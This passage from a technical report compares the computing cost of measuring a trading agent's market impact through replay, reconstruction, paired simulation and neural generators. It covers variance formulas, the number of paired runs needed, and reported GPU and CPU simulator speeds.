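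Two changes can reduce the extra simulation in each episode. The developer can run each copy for only 20 steps, so the 1,000 copies take 20,000 steps, or 20 extra episodes, but the comparison then misses any later impact. Alternatively, the developer can pick one decision at random in each episode and run its copy to the end. This adds half an episode on average, and multiplying the result by 1,000 gives the right total on average. But that total varies a great deal with the decision picked, so training would probably need many more episodes.

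### Repeated draws in a reconstruction

To remove an agent from a record that includes it, Leclère and colleagues draw M possible markets without the agent for each recorded episode and average the resulting impacts. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of simulated orders, so one draw should take about as long as one run of a simple simulated market. The draws can run in parallel.

They present this as a way to analyse trades after they have happened. It can also support training, because the rebuilt markets don't depend on the policy the agent learns next. A firm could rebuild each recorded day 100 times, save the results and insert new versions of the agent into them, so it would make the 100 draws only once per recorded day. If it keeps collecting new episodes from a live market, however, it needs M new draws for each one.

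Inserting an agent into an agent-free record takes even less computation. The record supplies the no-agent price, and the rebuilt market with the agent can serve as the training episode. The algorithm moves forward in time and uses only what has happened so far, so it should work even when the agent chooses its orders along the way. A single draw then needs no extra runs, while averaging the impact of the same orders over M draws needs M − 1 extra runs.

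Turning queues into prices can take far more computation than rebuilding the queues. The pricing rule includes the expected effect of future trades. Without a formula for that effect, the developer has to simulate many possible futures from each moment at which the penalty applies. With 100 draws, 1,000 such moments and 100 futures from each, one episode requires 10 million short simulations. Leclère and colleagues derive a formula that avoids these simulations for the simplest version of the model, in which the net flow of limit orders and the price effect of a trade are both linear functions of the queue. With this formula, the program only has to update a few running totals after each trade (four with the parameters they used).

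### How many pairs it takes to detect one tick

A single pair of runs rarely shows the agent's average impact. Buffalo and colleagues give the variance of the average difference over n pairs, which for two prices with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ (rho) is

2σ² (1 − ρ) / n.

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average. To detect an effect of size Δ (delta) at three standard errors, the developer sets Δ equal to three times the standard error, which gives

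n = 18 σ² (1 − ρ) / Δ².

Suppose the price at a given moment varies across simulated days with a standard deviation of 10 ticks, and the agent moves it by 1 tick on average.

| Correlation between the two prices | Standard deviation of one difference, in ticks | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15.5 | 2,160 |
| 0 (independent runs) | 14.1 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 900 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 18 |

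A correlation of 0.95 reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of twenty. Klein and colleagues found a more than tenfold saving in some disease simulations, which would correspond to a correlation above 0.9. Buffalo and colleagues warn that when the random draws in paired runs don't line up, reusing a seed can make the variance larger than with independent runs, as in the first row.

These numbers are minimums, because with 90 pairs the estimate is as likely to fall below three standard errors as above. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the developer needs about twice as many pairs, roughly 180 correlated or 3,700 independent. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a tick takes 100 times as many pairs as detecting one of a whole tick, or 9,000 at a correlation of 0.95.

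Saving the no-agent runs for reuse helps less than good pairing. Even with enough saved runs to make the average no-agent price practically exact, the runs with the agent still add noise, and detecting a 1-tick difference takes 900 of them. Pairing at a correlation of 0.95 reduces that to 90.

The learning algorithm averages over many episodes, so it doesn't have to detect the impact within a single one. Frey and colleagues update their agent after collecting ten steps from each of 1,000 markets. With a thousand pairs and a correlation of 0.95, an average impact of 0.3 ticks would be three standard errors from zero. But the agent has to learn which of its actions caused the impact. If it takes a particular action in only 1 per cent of the pairs, it has only ten examples of that action, and the smallest detectable effect rises to 3 ticks.

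Taking the absolute value for each pair makes it harder to tell whether an agent moved the price. If the leftover variation at a correlation of 0.95 comes from misaligned draws, an agent with no impact is penalised about 2.5 ticks on average, and an agent that moves the price by one tick is penalised only 0.13 ticks more. Averaging 90 pairs before taking the absolute value would cut the false penalty to about 0.3 ticks, but scoring one set of orders would then take 180 runs. Fixing the alignment would take much less compute.

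Aligning the draws also takes computation, and the amount depends on the method. Klein and colleagues give each simulated person a numbered slot and draw a list of random numbers long enough to reach the highest slot in use. If the people in slots 0, 5 and 21 need a number, the program draws 22 and uses three. This would be wasteful in a market where traders usually wake one at a time. Computing each number directly from the seed and a label for the decision avoids drawing unused numbers.

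*KineticSim* (Jayakody and Jayakody, 2026) uses this approach in a market simulator. Each random number depends only on the seed, the trader's identification number, the step and the purpose of the draw. This also saves memory, because the program doesn't have to store a generator for each trader, and there may be millions. However, the identification numbers continue from one simulated market to the next, so two markets in the same batch receive different draws. A developer would therefore have to run the two halves of a pair in separate batches, at the same position in each. The agent should stay in the second batch without sending orders, because removing it would shift the identification numbers in later markets.

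### Replay on graphics processors

The time each run takes depends heavily on the hardware. A graphics processing unit (GPU) can do the same calculation for thousands of markets at once, but it can't speed up a single market much because the matching engine has to process orders one after another.

Frey and colleagues measured running times in 2023 on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, a gaming GPU. Running 500 steps in each of 10 markets took 69 seconds, and doing the same in 1,000 markets took 329 seconds, so a hundred times the work took less than five times as long. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 markets took seven times as long. Extra runs without the agent therefore add little time while the GPU has spare capacity, but once it is busy, the time grows nearly in proportion to the number of runs. With only 10 markets, the GPU took 13.8 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.5 milliseconds for a program on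 one CPU core, so a developer who wants to check a handful of trades may be better off without a GPU.

In a training test, JAX-LOB processed 550 steps per second, compared with 74 for a similar program that ran its markets one at a time on a 32-core CPU. Each step contained 100 recorded messages for Amazon shares. Both programs updated the agent on an Nvidia A40 GPU.

By November 2025, Mohl and colleagues had extended the system to several learning agents and made it much faster. The table gives the speeds they reported, in steps per second, with agents acting at random and not learning. Their system, JaxMARL-HFT, ran 4,000 markets on one Nvidia L40S GPU. Its CPU version and ABIDES-Gym each used 64 cores, while PyMarketSim used only one.

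| Orders per step | Agents of each type | JaxMARL-HFT | Its version for ordinary processors | ABIDES-Gym | PyMarketSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 21,969 | 1,805 | 734 | 463 |
| 1 | 1 | 351,119 | 4,896 | 2,979 | 10,830 |
| 100 | 10 | 10,724 | 30 | | |
| 1 | 10 | 48,312 | 114 | | |

During training, the GPU system was about 5 to 35 times as fast as the others with one agent of each type. With ten of each type, it was 200 to 240 times as fast as its own CPU version, but it was not compared with ABIDES-Gym or PyMarketSim because neither can train several agents at once. Much of the gain in training comes from keeping the markets and the neural networks on the same GPU, which avoids moving data back and forth.

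The speeds in the first row are for different tasks. JaxMARL-HFT replays recorded orders that never react to the agent, whereas ABIDES-Gym simulates traders who can react. The next table converts these speeds into simulation times for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, excluding learning time.

| Runs without the agent | JaxMARL-HFT (replay) | ABIDES-Gym (traders who can react) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 minutes | 3.8 hours |
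| One for each of 500 seeds | not needed | 4.0 hours |
| One for each episode | 15 minutes | 7.6 hours |
| One branch for each decision | 2.6 days | 79 days |

With replay, the third row applies only if other agents are learning. In a simulated market, the penalty adds almost no computation if the runs without the agent are saved, and even a new run for each episode is manageable. Branching at every decision takes too much computation for most developers who want traders to react.

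Byrd reports that the simulator minABIDES, which mixes replay with traders who can react, processes about 5,000 messages per second and usually needs less than 500 megabytes of memory. At that speed, an hour with 86,615 events, like the one Balch and colleagues replayed, would take at least 17 seconds per run. The program saves the opening book after building it once, so later runs from the same starting time begin much faster. This helps with paired runs, which always share a starting point.

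### Fast auctions and slow neural networks

KineticSim, published in June 2026, is far faster than any of these systems by its own measure, agent events per second, where an agent event is one trader's decision in one step. It processed up to 54.7 billion agent events per second on one Nvidia RTX 5090. At that rate, simulating 8,192 markets with 1,024 traders each for 500 steps takes about 0.08 seconds, and 1,800 independent pairs would take a fraction of a second.

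KineticSim collects orders during each step and then trades as many as possible at a single price, rather than simulating a continuous limit order book. Jayakody and Jayakody did not time it against ABIDES or JAX-LOB because those systems match orders one by one in price-time priority. KineticSim ran 64 markets 315 times as fast as a program for the same auctions written with JAX, the software behind JAX-LOB, but ran its largest workload only 12 times as fast.

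Its traders are also very simple. Noise traders choose prices at random around the mid-price, momentum traders follow its last movement, and market makers quote at a fixed distance from it. None estimates what the asset is worth, so little may bring the price back after the agent trades. They don't look at the orders waiting behind the best prices either, so a misleading bid there wouldn't prompt them to trade.

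It is also unclear how much of this speed would remain during training. KineticSim saves time by keeping its data in the GPU's fastest memory for all 500 steps. A learning agent has to choose an order at each step, so its neural network would have to run inside the same program or interrupt it. A fixed trading schedule avoids this problem, so the design is better suited to auditing a finished strategy in an auction market than to training one.

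Neural order-flow generators are at the other extreme. Nigmatulin and colleagues timed single runs of about 40,000 messages. The simple statistical models took about 4 seconds on an ordinary processor. On one Nvidia H100 GPU, the three neural generators with short memories took 39 to 54 seconds, and the two that read 4,000 earlier messages took about 12 minutes.

At these speeds, 10,000 training episodes run one at a time would take 4.5 to 6 days with a short-memory generator and 83 days with a long-memory one. Adding a second run without the agent to each episode would double these times. Running many markets together on each GPU should shorten them, and the developer can save and reuse the runs without the agent, since they depend only on the starting data and the seed. For an audit, 90 pairs of runs would take about 2 to 2.7 hours with a short memory and 36 hours with a long one. These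 generators overreact to trades so strongly that the extra computing time doesn't yet produce a better estimate.

### Cost by method

The table counts market runs beyond the one in which the agent trains.

| Method | Extra cost per episode | What the developer can save | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, agent-free record | None | The no-agent price at every step | Training |
| Deletion replay, agent-containing record | One run per recorded episode, then none | The price with the agent's old orders removed | Audit; training with caution |
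| Fitted impact curve | A short calculation, no runs | The curve | Training |
| Paired simulation, reused seeds | One run per seed, shared among its episodes | The no-agent price for each seed | Training |
| Paired simulation, new seed each time | One run | Nothing useful later | Training, if the simulator is fast |
| Paired simulation, other traders learning | One run for each penalised agent | Runs that last only until the others change | Training with few agents, or in turns |
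| Stop-now branches, 1,000 decisions | About 500 runs | Nothing beyond the episode | Audit; training with a sample of decisions |
| Reconstruction, agent inserted | None for one draw, M − 1 for M draws | The recorded no-agent price | Training, if a pricing formula exists |
| Reconstruction, agent removed | M draws per recorded episode | The rebuilt no-agent markets | Audit; training on saved markets |
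| Neural generator | One run, from 39 seconds to 12 minutes | The no-agent run for each start and seed | Audit, once its reactions are realistic |
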